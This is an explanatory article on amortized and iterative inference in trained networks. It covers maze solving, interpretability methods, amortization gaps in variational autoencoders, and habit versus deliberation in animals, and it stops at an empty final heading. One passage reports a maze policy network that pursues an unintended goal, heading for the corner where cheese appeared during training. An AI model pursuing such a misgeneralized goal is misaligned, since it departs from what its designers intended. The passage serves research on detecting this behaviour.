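# Amortized and iterative inference in trained neural networks, and how to detect internal search

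## How a trained network can reach an answer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. During training, a program runs the function on many examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts each constant in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the constants stay fixed while the network runs on new inputs. Training pushes the outputs towards the correct ones but doesn't specify how the network computes them.

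A trained network could answer every new case with a single mapping it learned in training. Researchers call this amortized inference, after the accounting practice of spreading one cost over many uses, because the computation spent on learning the mapping serves many cases. The network could instead repeatedly improve a candidate answer for each case at run time, which is iterative inference. Search is a kind of iterative inference in which a system generates several candidates, evaluates them and uses the evaluations to choose one. A network may also combine amortized and iterative inference, and a correct answer looks the same whichever way the network reached it.

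### One maze, solved twice

An example task is to find the shortest path from a start S to a goal G on a 5 by 5 grid. Each cell is either open (a dot) or wall (#), and each move goes one cell up, down, left or right.

```
S . . . .
. # # # .
. . . # .
. # . # .
. # G . .
```

Suppose that somebody has already solved every maze of this size and written the solutions in a table. With 25 cells in one of two states each, there are 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 wall layouts. The start can be any of 25 cells and the goal any of the other 24, which makes 600 pairs. The table needs up to 600 × 2²⁵ entries, about 2 × 10¹⁰. (Only a quarter of them have both the start and the goal on open cells, and some of those have no path, hence "up to".)

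A person using the table reads the grid row by row, writing 1 for a wall and 0 for anything else, and gets 00000 01110 00010 01010 01000. Read as a binary number, this is 461,128. The entry for layout 461,128, start cell 1 and goal cell 23 is "down, down, right, right, down, down". This is lookup, and the person never has to consider where a move leads.

Walling off the second cell of the third row changes the layout number to 469,320, and the entry there is "right four times, down four times, left twice". The mazes differ in one cell, but the old entry doesn't help find the new path.

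A wavefront algorithm needs no table. Write 0 on the goal. Then apply one local rule to the whole grid: every open cell that has no number yet and touches a cell numbered n gets n + 1. Repeat. The start gets its number, 6, in the sixth round, and after eight rounds every open cell has one:

```
6 7 8 7 6
5 # # # 5
4 3 2 # 4
5 # 1 # 3
6 # 0 1 2
```

Moving from the start to a lower-numbered cell at each step gives the same six moves as the table. On a 5 by 5 grid, the rule never needs more than 24 rounds, because each round that changes anything numbers at least one of the 24 cells other than the goal. With the extra wall, the same rule reaches the start in the tenth round and gives the ten-step detour. Given more rounds, it would also solve a 50 by 50 maze, for which a table would have to cover 2²⁵⁰⁰ layouts.

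No network of ordinary size could hold the full table. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) reports on networks with about 1.2 and 9.6 million parameters. The larger one output the exact shortest path in 82% of the 6 by 6 mazes held out from training. But this counting argument rules out only the complete table. A network can still amortize by storing regularities that many mazes share, such as "step towards the goal unless a wall is in the way". This is a heuristic, a rule that is usually but not always right. In the maze above, it cannot determine the first move, because right and down both bring the walker nearer to G, but going right takes longer.

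### Weights, activations and layers

A network's weights are the constants learned in training, and its activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input. In the wavefront method, the rule corresponds to the weights and the numbers pencilled on the grid correspond to the activations. In the table method, nearly everything is in the weights.

A network computes its activations in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as input. One run from input to output is a forward pass. An ordinary six-layer network has six stages of computation for every maze, easy or hard. If each layer carried out one round of the wavefront, six layers would be just enough to reach S in the maze above, but four too few in the version with the extra wall. A layer may do more than one round's work, so the number of layers is only a rough guide to how many rounds the network can complete. A recurrent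 network applies the same weights repeatedly to its own activations, so it can run more rounds without more weights.

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) describes a recurrent model with only 18 learned weights. Trained on 30 by 30 mazes that have a single route, it solved every test maze. The weights amount to a rule known as dead-end filling, which starts with every open cell switched on and repeatedly switches off cells that lead nowhere. On the 5 by 5 maze above, this rule would remove the two cells at the lower left and then stop, because the other 16 open cells form a ring, which has no dead ends. For the same reason, the model solved none of the test mazes in Maze-Hard, a benchmark of full-size mazes that contain loops.

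Hoover and colleagues then gave each cell one hidden value, starting at zero. At every update, a cell's new value is the sum of its open neighbours' values, plus 1 if the cell is the goal, all divided by a learned constant greater than 4. After one update only the goal has a value above zero, after two its neighbours do as well, and a cell d steps away gets its first non-zero value at update d + 1. The values again spread as a wavefront, but they shrink with distance from the goal, whereas the pencilled numbers grew. The enlarged model has 29 learned numbers and solved 999 of 1,000 test mazes. This shows how small an iterative solution can be, but it is weak evidence about what a general-purpose network would learn, because the designers made cells interact only with nearby cells and gave the hidden layer its signal at the goal.

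The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is such a general-purpose network. It takes its input as a sequence of tokens, which in ordinary text are words or pieces of words. Ivanitskiy and colleagues wrote each maze as a list of connected cells followed by the start and the goal, and their transformers output the path one cell at a time. At each token's position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the stream is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this sum, and whatever it adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Partial results, such as distances for the cells near the goal, could therefore stay in the stream for later layers to extend.

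Standard transformers do not reuse a layer's weights within a forward pass, but they run many passes to generate a sequence. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the program behind a chat window appends each new token to the input and runs the whole model again, which the user does not see. A transformer that solves a maze could therefore work step by step both from layer to layer within one pass and from one output cell to the next.

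### Looking inside

Suppose a network receives the 5 by 5 maze and outputs "down". To find out how it reached that answer, researchers have to examine its activations.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. For the maze, it might read a cell's distance from the goal. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream at a single token, the marker that opens the path, and could reconstruct most of the maze's walls from that one list of numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it to produce the answer. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a recurrent network of 27 million weights that solves 30 by 30 mazes. Their probes could tell from its final activations whether its output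 was a valid path, with up to 95.7% accuracy. But erasing the directions that the probes relied on changed performance about as little as erasing random directions.

Activation patching tests for use. Run the network on the maze with the extra wall, where the right first move is "right", and save the activations. Then run it on the original maze, but overwrite the activations at one place with the saved ones. If the output flips from "down" to "right", that place carries information that separates the two mazes and that the rest of the network acts on. (The same technique goes by causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.)

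A good patching experiment also needs a control. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, and found 11 groups of activations that seemed to track the cheese. Patching in those activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the network's preferred move at a fork in 40% of 200 mazes. In the control, the activations came from a maze with the cheese in the same spot, and the preferred move changed in 11%. The difference is evidence that these activations represent the cheese's position, and the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

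An ablation removes a component, or sets it to zero, to see what depends on it. If some part of a network spreads distances outward from the goal, zeroing it should ruin the answer to the 5 by 5 maze. Ablation and patching can suggest that different components matter, and in HRM either experiment alone would have been misleading. HRM keeps two sets of activations, a high-level state and a low-level state that it updates more often. When Rodrigues and Kang ablated the high-level state at every step, the share of valid paths fell by 32.5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the low-level state. Patching in states from another maze gave nearly the opposite result. A foreign low-level state lowered the share by 43 to 56 points from the fourth step on, while a foreign high-level state did little harm until the last step. They interpret this to mean that the low-level state carries the route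 in progress and the high-level state matters most for producing the output.

With the logit lens, researchers apply the network's output layer to an intermediate layer to read what the network would answer if it stopped there. On the 5 by 5 maze, the lens might show equal scores for "right" and "down" in the early layers and a higher score for "down" later. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), the paper that introduced HRM, includes similar pictures for a maze, in which the intermediate outputs seem to contain several paths at once, then lose the blocked and inefficient ones. This looks a lot like search, but Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM's maze solutions largely settle after the first update of the high-level state, which makes a long process of elimination unlikely. The lens can also mislead, because intermediate layers need not store information in the format that the output layer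 uses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that on two language models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top answer in more than half the layers was often the input token. The paper's tuned lens adds a learned translation for each layer.

### Why the difference matters

Someone who knows a network's method can often predict what it will do on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers behind *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) compared a recurrent network called DT-Net with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of varying size. The two gave the same output 98.8% of the time, including the same wrong output where dead-end filling fails. So loops should defeat DT-Net, and one can say so before trying it. (The match holds at least for mazes whose start lies in a dead end.)

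Other failures have less to do with how the network finds a route. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer that failed on mazes with more connections than its training examples had. When they instead activated the internal feature for one extra connection, without lengthening the input, the network's path changed as if the connection were there in 35% of cases, so input length was evidently part of the problem.

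Whether more computation helps also depends on the method. After five rounds of the wavefront, the start of the 5 by 5 maze still has no number, and a sixth round solves the maze. More computation doesn't improve an answer looked up in a table.

Mini and colleagues studied a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes where the cheese always lay in the top right part. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network often steered the mouse past it to that corner, and still navigated the maze just as well. If a network's routes are stored responses, its training gives some idea of how it would reach an unintended goal like this corner. A network that compares possible routes at run time might take one that nobody foresaw.

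## Amortized inference and the amortization gap

The terms "amortized" and "iterative" come from statistics, where researchers can use a formula to score every candidate answer and calculate how much quality is lost by using a shared mapping. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces "amortized" to research on variational inference, a way of estimating hidden causes from data.

### Hidden causes and the evidence lower bound

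A latent-variable model assumes that each piece of data x comes from something unobserved, z. For pictures of handwritten digits, z might be a short list of numbers that determine which digit it is, how much it slants and how thick the pen was. The prior p(z) is the probability of each z before seeing the picture, and the likelihood p(x|z) is the probability of the picture x if z produced it. In a deep model, a neural network called the generator (or decoder) computes the likelihood.

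Inference runs the other way, from a picture to the values of z that could have produced it. The complete answer is a probability distribution called the posterior, and Bayes's rule gives it:

```
p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x)
```

The denominator p(x), called the evidence, is the total probability of the picture over all possible z. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) explain in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* that if z is one of K classes of sentence, a computer can find p(x) by trying all K and adding up the results. If z is a list of continuous numbers, the sum becomes an integral, which in general nobody can solve exactly.

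Variational inference approximates the posterior p(z|x) with the closest distribution q in a chosen family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians (bell curves). The numbers that specify q, such as a Gaussian's mean and variance, are called the variational parameters. Closeness is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q(z) − log p(z|x) over values of z drawn from q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

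The KL divergence contains the posterior, which is the thing nobody can calculate. But Bayes's rule lets one replace log p(z|x) with log p(x,z) − log p(x), where p(x,z) stands for p(z) p(x|z). Since log p(x) is the same for every z, it comes out of the average:

```
KL(q, posterior) = log p(x) − L[q]
L[q] = average over z from q of [log p(x,z) − log q(z)]
```

Every term in L[q] can be computed or estimated by sampling. Because the divergence is never negative, L[q] never exceeds log p(x), so it is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Since log p(x) does not depend on q, changing q to raise the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. We can therefore move q towards the posterior without knowing the posterior.

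### One optimization per case, or one encoder for all

Iterative inference handles each picture separately, starting from new random variational parameters. It calculates the gradient of the ELBO (the direction in which the ELBO rises fastest, and how steeply), moves the parameters a small step in that direction, and repeats.

Amortized inference uses a second neural network, the encoder, which maps the picture to the variational parameters in one forward pass. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to raise the average ELBO over the whole dataset. A generator and an encoder trained together this way form a variational autoencoder (VAE).

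Amortization can make inference much faster. For a VAE trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, Amos reports that the encoder processes a batch of 1,024 images in 0.4 milliseconds, while optimizing from scratch to the same quality takes about 8 seconds. Training repeats this inference at every update, so amortization makes it practical to train large models of this kind.

But the encoder uses the same weights for every picture, and the best parameters for each picture may not follow any rule it can express. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, work out when a shared function can exactly match separate optimization for each observation. It can in simple hierarchical models, a broad class in which each observation has its own latent variable, but not in models such as hidden Markov models. Each hidden state in a hidden Markov model depends on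 the one before it, so observations elsewhere in the sequence also carry information about it.

### Splitting the gap

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separate what the encoder loses from what any member of the family would lose. Let q be the encoder's output for a picture and q* the best member of the family for that same picture. The total shortfall, the inference gap, is log p(x) − L[q]. Adding and subtracting L[q*] splits it in two:

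```
log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])
  inference gap =  approximation gap +  amortization gap
```

The approximation gap is the KL divergence to the posterior from q*, the member of the variational family with the highest ELBO. Further optimization within the family cannot reduce it. The amortization gap is the additional divergence from using q instead of q*. Neither gap can be negative, because KL divergence is never negative and no member of the family has a smaller divergence than q*.

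For example, let z come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let x be a measurement of z with added Gaussian noise. The noise variance s² is 1 for some measurements and 4 for others, and we know which applies to each. The exact posterior over z is a Gaussian with mean x/(1 + s²) and variance s²/(1 + s²).

Now suppose that an encoder outputs the correct variance in both cases but leaves the noise out of its formula for the mean. It always gives 0.35x, halfway between the correct 0.5x and 0.2x. For two Gaussians that share a variance v and have means a distance d apart, the KL divergence is d²/2v. At x = 2 this gives:

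| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Posterior variance | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Encoder's mean | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Amortization gap (nats) | 0.09 | 0.056 |

The approximation gap is zero in both columns because the exact posterior is itself Gaussian. No other shared coefficient removes the amortization gap. If the two noise levels are equally common, 0.317x gives the smallest average gap over all measurements. At x = 2, it lowers the second gap to 0.034 but raises the first to 0.134.

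An approximation gap appears if x is the sum of two such latent variables plus noise of variance 1. When x is high, either of them could be the reason, so in the posterior a higher value of one goes with a lower value of the other (their correlation is −0.5). A factorized Gaussian treats the two as independent, so even the best one is 0.144 nats from the posterior for every x.

Optimizing for the individual case reduces the amortization gap. With noise variance 1, the gradient of the ELBO with respect to the mean is (1.0 − 0.7)/0.5 = 0.6. One step of size 0.25 moves the mean by 0.15, to 0.85, and cuts the gap from 0.09 to 0.0225. With noise variance 4, the gradient at the same starting point is −0.375, so the same procedure moves the mean down. The gradient step takes into account the noise variance, which is in the ELBO but not in the encoder's formula.

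### How large the gaps are in trained networks

Cremer and colleagues trained VAEs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 3-bit CIFAR, a set of colour photographs in which they reduced each of a pixel's three colour values to on or off. After training, they took 1,000 training pictures each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 100 from CIFAR. For each picture, they optimized the variational parameters, starting from the prior instead of the encoder's output, until the ELBO had not improved for 1,000 steps, and used the result as an estimate of q*.

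They did this for a factorized Gaussian and for a more flexible family, which passes simple distributions through learned transformations called flows. The gaps, in nats, were:

| Dataset | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Factorized Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Factorized Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
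| 3-bit CIFAR | Factorized Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

With a factorized Gaussian, the amortization gap makes up about half of the total inference gap on MNIST and 72% on 3-bit CIFAR. The amortization gap in nats is also larger on CIFAR, partly because a CIFAR image has 3,072 values and an MNIST image has 784. Per value, it is still about seven times as large.

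The two columns differ in certainty. The approximation gap depends on log p(x), which cannot be computed exactly for these models, so Cremer and colleagues used the higher of two lower bounds as an estimate. Their check on simulated data put the error within 0.1 nats for the two simpler datasets and within 1 nat for CIFAR. This error does not affect the amortization gap, because log p(x) cancels out. However, if the optimizer sometimes missed the best q*, the true amortization gaps are larger than the table shows.

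Widening the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortization gap for the factorized Gaussian from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. The approximation gap did not shrink. Some of the benefit attributed to flexible variational families may also come from extra encoder capacity. Cremer and colleagues froze a generator and trained an encoder with no hidden layers for it. The amortization gap was 43.22 nats with a factorized Gaussian and 12.86 with a flow. The approximation gap fell only from 1.91 to 0.43, so most of the gain came from the flow's parameters compensating for the weak encoder.

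Another way to add capacity is to let the encoder's weights vary with the input. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) describes a VAE in which a second network adjusts the shared encoder for each image. This adjustment reduced the amortization gap without any optimization at run time.

The approximation gaps are small partly because the generator adapts to the approximation. Training also adjusts the generator's weights to raise the ELBO, and one way to raise it is to make the posteriors easier for the chosen family to fit. Cremer and colleagues tested this by fitting factorized Gaussians to the posteriors of generators that had trained with the flexible family. On MNIST, the best factorized Gaussian fell 24.6 nats short of log p(x), compared with 1.43 nats for a generator that had trained with factorized Gaussians. Generators with more layers also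 had smaller approximation gaps (3.90 nats with no hidden layers, 1.63 with four). So a small gap means that the approximation is close to this generator's posterior, which training has partly shaped to suit the approximation.

### Starting from the encoder and improving the answer

If an encoder gives a fast but imperfect answer and gradient steps improve it, the obvious thing is to do both. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, train a network to work this way:

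1. The encoder reads x and outputs initial variational parameters.
2. A fixed number of gradient steps on the ELBO, say 20, refine them for this x.
3. The generator's weights change so as to raise the ELBO at the refined parameters.
4. The encoder's weights change for the same purpose, which requires differentiating through all the refinement steps.

Step 4 trains the encoder to give a good starting point, whereas an ordinary VAE trains it to give a good final answer. In the Gaussian example with noise variance 1, a step of size 0.25 halves the distance to the correct mean. Moving the encoder's output by 0.1 therefore moves the refined mean by only 0.05, and the training signal reaching the encoder is half as strong. With 20 such steps, the signal would almost vanish. Kim and colleagues saw something similar in practice: unless they limited the size of the gradients, the model sometimes came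 to depend on the refinement, and the encoder gave poor starting points.

The first test of the method used artificial sequences from a purpose-built generator, which made it possible to estimate the ideal score, 19.63 nats per sequence (lower is better). An encoder alone reached 21.77, and 20 gradient steps from a random start reached 22.33. Combining the two reached 20.13, which removes about three quarters of the encoder's gap from the ideal score.

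On a set of Yahoo questions, the combined method achieved a perplexity of 60.4. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each point.) A plain language model with no latent variable scored 61.6, and an ordinary VAE scored 62.5. The VAE had undergone posterior collapse, a common problem with text. Its encoder produced nearly the prior distribution for every input, and its generator did not use z.

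Refining the finished VAE's guesses with forty gradient steps at test time did not fix this, and lowered perplexity only from 62.7 to 62.3. An earlier hybrid, which refined during training but taught the encoder only from its own first guess, also fell short, at 62.7. Most of the benefit came from training the generator and encoder together with the refinement steps. Taking more steps at test time than in training brought no further improvement.

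Refinement takes a lot of computation, since every step needs another forward and backward pass through the generator. In *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019) average over all the distributions produced during refinement when they update the generator, instead of using only the last one. This consistently performed better.

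A good first guess can also improve results more than extra optimization steps. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, Kim and colleagues' method with 10 steps scored slightly better than a model trained with 80 steps from random starts (90.20 against 90.27 nats). *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (2026) reports a similar result for recovering a fractal's generating formulas from a picture of it. Optimization from the network's prediction beat optimization from a random start, even when the random start had twice the budget. The advantage depended on how much structure the test pictures shared with the training pictures. On an outside benchmark, refining the prediction matched the average accuracy of a leading per-picture optimizer and failed less often, but that optimizer reached a closer fit on most pictures.

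### Learning the update itself

The step size of 0.25 in the Gaussian example was arbitrary. A better choice is the posterior variance, which the encoder already outputs. One step then moves the mean from 0.7 to the exact answer in both cases: 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.0 with noise variance 1, and 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.4 with noise variance 4. The same update rule works for both noise levels, although the formula 0.35x, which computes the mean directly, did not.

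*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) trains a network to learn such a rule. At each iteration, the network receives the current variational parameters and the gradient of the ELBO, and outputs new parameters. In another version, it receives errors instead of the gradient, which measure how far the generator's reconstruction is from the data and how far z is from the prior. Because the network applies one learned rule repeatedly, the method is both amortized and iterative.

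The ordinary encoder is a special case of iterative inference. Before the first iteration, the variational parameters are the same for every picture, so the reconstruction is too, and the error is the picture minus a constant, rescaled. A network that receives this error and runs for only one iteration therefore has the same information as an encoder that receives the picture.

Marino and colleagues trained their network with 16 iterations on MNIST. On average, it reached better estimates than standard optimizers in fewer iterations, and it remained stable when run for hundreds. The iterative networks modeled all three datasets tested better than ordinary encoders did, slightly on MNIST (83.84 against 84.14 nats) and by much more on RCV1, a collection of news text (perplexity 285 against 323). As always with such methods, the improvement required more computation per case.

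### When the case is a whole task

Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Iterative Amortized Inference*, apply amortized inference to learning. Each case is a task with its own labelled examples, instead of the single picture or sentence in earlier examples, and the answer is a way to label new inputs. Ordinary training solves each task from scratch, but an amortized learner has already been trained on many tasks and adapts to a new one quickly.

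Mittal and colleagues sort such learners by what their training produces. A learned optimizer is a network that takes another model's gradients and outputs changes to that model's weights, so the shared part is the update rule. During in-context learning, a language model reads a few examples in its input and then handles a new query without changing its weights, so the shared part is the whole mapping from examples and query to prediction. They also consider an intermediate design, in which one network condenses the examples into a short code and another uses the code to make predictions.

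A transformer can read only a limited number of examples at once (at most 100 in these experiments), so it receives the data in small batches. For in-context learning, the network takes a batch, the query and its own previous prediction at each step, and outputs a revised prediction. Training rewards each step only for its immediate improvement. With a single step, this is ordinary in-context learning.

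More steps usually reduced the error. On MNIST with scrambled pixels and relabelled digits, it fell from 24.9% after one step to 12.4% after five and 9.7% after ten. On groups of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the corresponding errors were 43.0%, 13.3% and 12.3%. The exceptions included a test of inferring the causal order of 20 variables under conditions unlike those in training, where the error fell from 0.51 to 0.33 after five steps, then rose to 0.61 after ten. Each step also brings a new batch of examples, so these results do not separate the effect of more computation from the effect of more data.

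Mittal and colleagues apply the network repeatedly in an outer loop. A separate question is whether a transformer also carries out a learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, across its layers within a single forward pass.

### A gap that a better design shrinks

Some amortization gaps come from a specific, avoidable loss of information. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) analyses one such gap. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a whole curve from a few measured points, along with how uncertain each prediction is. Computing it exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points. A neural process is a network that learns to approximate this calculation in time proportional to the number of points. It encodes each point separately, averages the encodings and predicts from the average.

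The averaging can erase the difference between informative and uninformative measurements. In Young's smallest example, each point has a location between 0 and 1, and the encoding is a single number that is positive to the left of the middle and negative to the right. Measuring at 0.10 and 0.90 gives an average of zero, and so does measuring at 0.45 and 0.55. But the first pair reduces the posterior variance from 1 to 0.30, while the second reduces it only to 0.94. The later layers receive the same average for both pairs, so the network has to give the same output for both, however large those layers are.

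The remedy is to average products of the encoded features as well, since squares, for example, do not cancel. With three features, the plain average passes on three numbers, but the posterior has six variances and correlations, and the averaged products supply all six. In Young's calculations, this made the amortization gap 5 times smaller with 50 points, 10 times smaller with 100 and 50 times smaller with 500. With eight features and 50 points, however, the two designs had the same gap because the extra features hardly affected the posterior. The analysis assumes a simplified network with a linear decoder.

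A network with enough capacity can still have a gap if training fails to use that capacity. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) examines networks that summarize a dataset and then infer the posterior from the summary. It attributes such gaps to training that gets stuck where the two parts meet, and offers a diagnostic to determine whether the summary or the inference causes the gap.

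### When a weaker encoder does better

*Amortized Inference Regularization* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) argues that a less capable encoder can be better when the dataset is small. The ELBO equals log p(x) minus the divergence between the encoder's output and the posterior, so training penalizes any generator whose posteriors the encoder can't match. If the encoder is limited to smooth functions, which give similar outputs for similar pictures, training favors a generator whose posteriors also vary smoothly. Such a generator is less likely to memorize peculiarities of the training pictures.

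Adding noise to the encoder's input or capping the size of its weights can make the encoder smoother. On held-out MNIST images, one version with noise improved the generator's score from 86.93 to 86.46 nats and reduced the total inference gap from 8.54 to 6.34. On Caltech 101 Silhouettes, the gap fell from 28.90 to 23.40. On Omniglot, the generator improved but the gap grew slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56.

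Cremer and colleagues' findings are compatible with this, because the gaps in their table were measured on training images. When they tracked the gaps on held-out Fashion-MNIST images, the encoder overfitted more than the generator in every model. The model with the larger encoder and the one with a flow described the held-out data about equally well, but the larger encoder's own outputs were clearly worse. A large encoder can therefore have a small gap on training data but a large one on new data.

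### From variational inference to other networks

Amortization doesn't require probabilities, and Amos defines it for any family of optimization problems. A context x defines a problem, an objective f(y; x) scores each candidate y, and the network predicts the best y from x. Training can either compare the predictions with known solutions or score them with f. Amos calls a model fully amortized if it has no access to the objective when it runs, and semi-amortized if it does, as in the hybrids above.

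In the 5 by 5 maze, x is the maze, y is a path and f is the path's length. The amortization gap is the number of extra steps in the network's path compared with the shortest one. For a robot, x is the current state and y is the action, and a network that maps states directly to actions (a policy) amortizes the choice. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) uses the same distinction to classify methods that learn from reward into those that optimize the choice anew in each state and those that learn one function for all states. Chess programs play better when tree search supplements their policy network, which is a practical sign of such a gap.

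Measuring the amortization gap requires an objective that can grade individual answers and an optimizer that can come close to the best one. Both exist for mazes, where the wavefront method finds the shortest path exactly. There is no agreed objective for a language model writing an essay, so the gap has no definite meaning there. The objective also has to be the right one, because the size of the gap depends on it. The network that steers a mouse to the top right corner of a maze has a large gap if the objective is to reach the cheese, and possibly none if it is to reach the corner.

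Measuring the gap accurately is not enough to determine how a network arrives at its answers. Take the Gaussian example with noise variance 1 and x = 2, where the correct mean is 1, and compare two networks. One computes x/(1 + s²) directly and has no gap. The other improves its estimate iteratively, starting from a mean of 0 and taking one gradient step of size 0.25 in each of five layers. The error halves at every layer, so the output is 0.969 and the gap is 0.001 nats. The two networks would be hard to tell apart from their outputs alone.

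A large gap is also poor evidence of whether a network iterates. If the second network had only one layer, it would output 0.5 and have a gap of 0.25 nats, which is larger than the 0.09-nat gap of the encoder that always outputs 0.35x and does not iterate.

Statisticians would call all of these networks amortized, because each answers in a single forward pass. They are also fully amortized in Amos's terms, because they are not given the objective. But the five-layer network has the gradient of the objective built into its weights, and does internally what a semi-amortized method does explicitly.

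## Habit and deliberation in animals and people

A network's outputs alone rarely show whether it iterates, and psychologists have the same difficulty with animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may be repeating a response that was rewarded before, or it may press because it expects the food and wants it. To find out which, experimenters change how much the rat wants the food and watch whether it still presses.

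### The outcome-devaluation test

An action is goal-directed if it depends on what the animal expects it to produce and how much the animal wants that outcome now. An action is habitual if the situation triggers it because it was rewarded there in the past, regardless of whether the animal still wants the outcome.

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the standard test for distinguishing habit from deliberation. A rat learns to press a left lever for pellets of one flavour and a right lever for pellets of another. Away from the levers, the experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness. The rat is next tested in extinction, meaning that it can press the levers but gets no pellets. If it connects each lever with its flavour, it will prefer the lever for the flavour that was not paired with illness. A rat that has stored only how rewarding each lever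 was will show no preference, because nothing has happened at the levers to change those stored values.

The test has to take place in extinction because a rat that received the spoiled pellets could learn from them that the lever is now bad, and then even a habit would change. The test uses a second lever because a rat that feels ill or gets no food may press less in general. That affects both levers equally, so only a preference between them counts as evidence.

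Rats usually respond to devaluation early in training but can stop responding to it after extensive practice. Many researchers interpret this as a shift from deliberation to habit, which would mean that practice has amortized the choice.

The test also works on people. Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, asked 18 men to fast for six hours and then choose between abstract pictures. Choosing some of the pictures delivered chocolate milk or tomato juice through a tube. After 150 choices, each man ate chocolate pudding or tomato soup until he found it unpleasant. He then made another 150 choices, with neither drink on offer. The more his choices shifted away from the devalued drink's picture, relative to the other drink's picture, the more goal-directed he was.

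An animal can pass the test with a single stored link from a lever to a flavour if it checks the flavour's current value before it presses, so passing does not require looking far ahead.

### Cached values and computed values

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan described the distinction in terms of reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from reward. They identified habits with model-free control and goal-directed action with model-based control. They proposed that the brain has both systems and relies on whichever is less uncertain in a given situation.

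A model-free agent stores a value for each action in each situation, an estimate of the reward that will follow. Each time it tries action A and receives reward r, it moves the stored (or cached) value Q(A) a little towards r:

```
new Q(A) = Q(A) + α × (r − Q(A))
```

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1, and the difference r − Q(A) is the reward prediction error. The agent usually chooses the action with the highest cached value. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) compares this to reading from a look-up table that the agent has built by trial and error.

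A model-based agent stores where each action leads and how good each destination is, and combines the two when it has to choose. Suppose that action A leads to state a with probability 0.8 and to state b otherwise, while action B does the reverse. Reward follows with probability 0.8 in state a and 0.2 in state b. Then:

```
value of A = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68
value of B = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32
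```

The two states then swap reward probabilities. Once a model-based agent knows this, the same calculation gives 0.32 for A and 0.68 for B, so it switches to B at its next choice, even if it hasn't tried B since the swap.

A model-free agent starts with the cached values 0.68 and 0.32 and must correct them through experience. If α is 0.1, each try closes a tenth of the remaining distance on average. After six tries of each action, A is still ahead, by 0.51 to 0.49, and B overtakes it only after the seventh. In practice it takes longer, because the agent mostly chooses A and so learns little about B.

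The cached values are a form of amortized inference, since the agent computed them over earlier trials. The model-based agent evaluates both actions at run time and chooses based on the results, which is a search with only two candidates. Such a search takes much more computation in longer tasks, since two possible actions at each of ten steps allow 1,024 sequences.

### The two-step task

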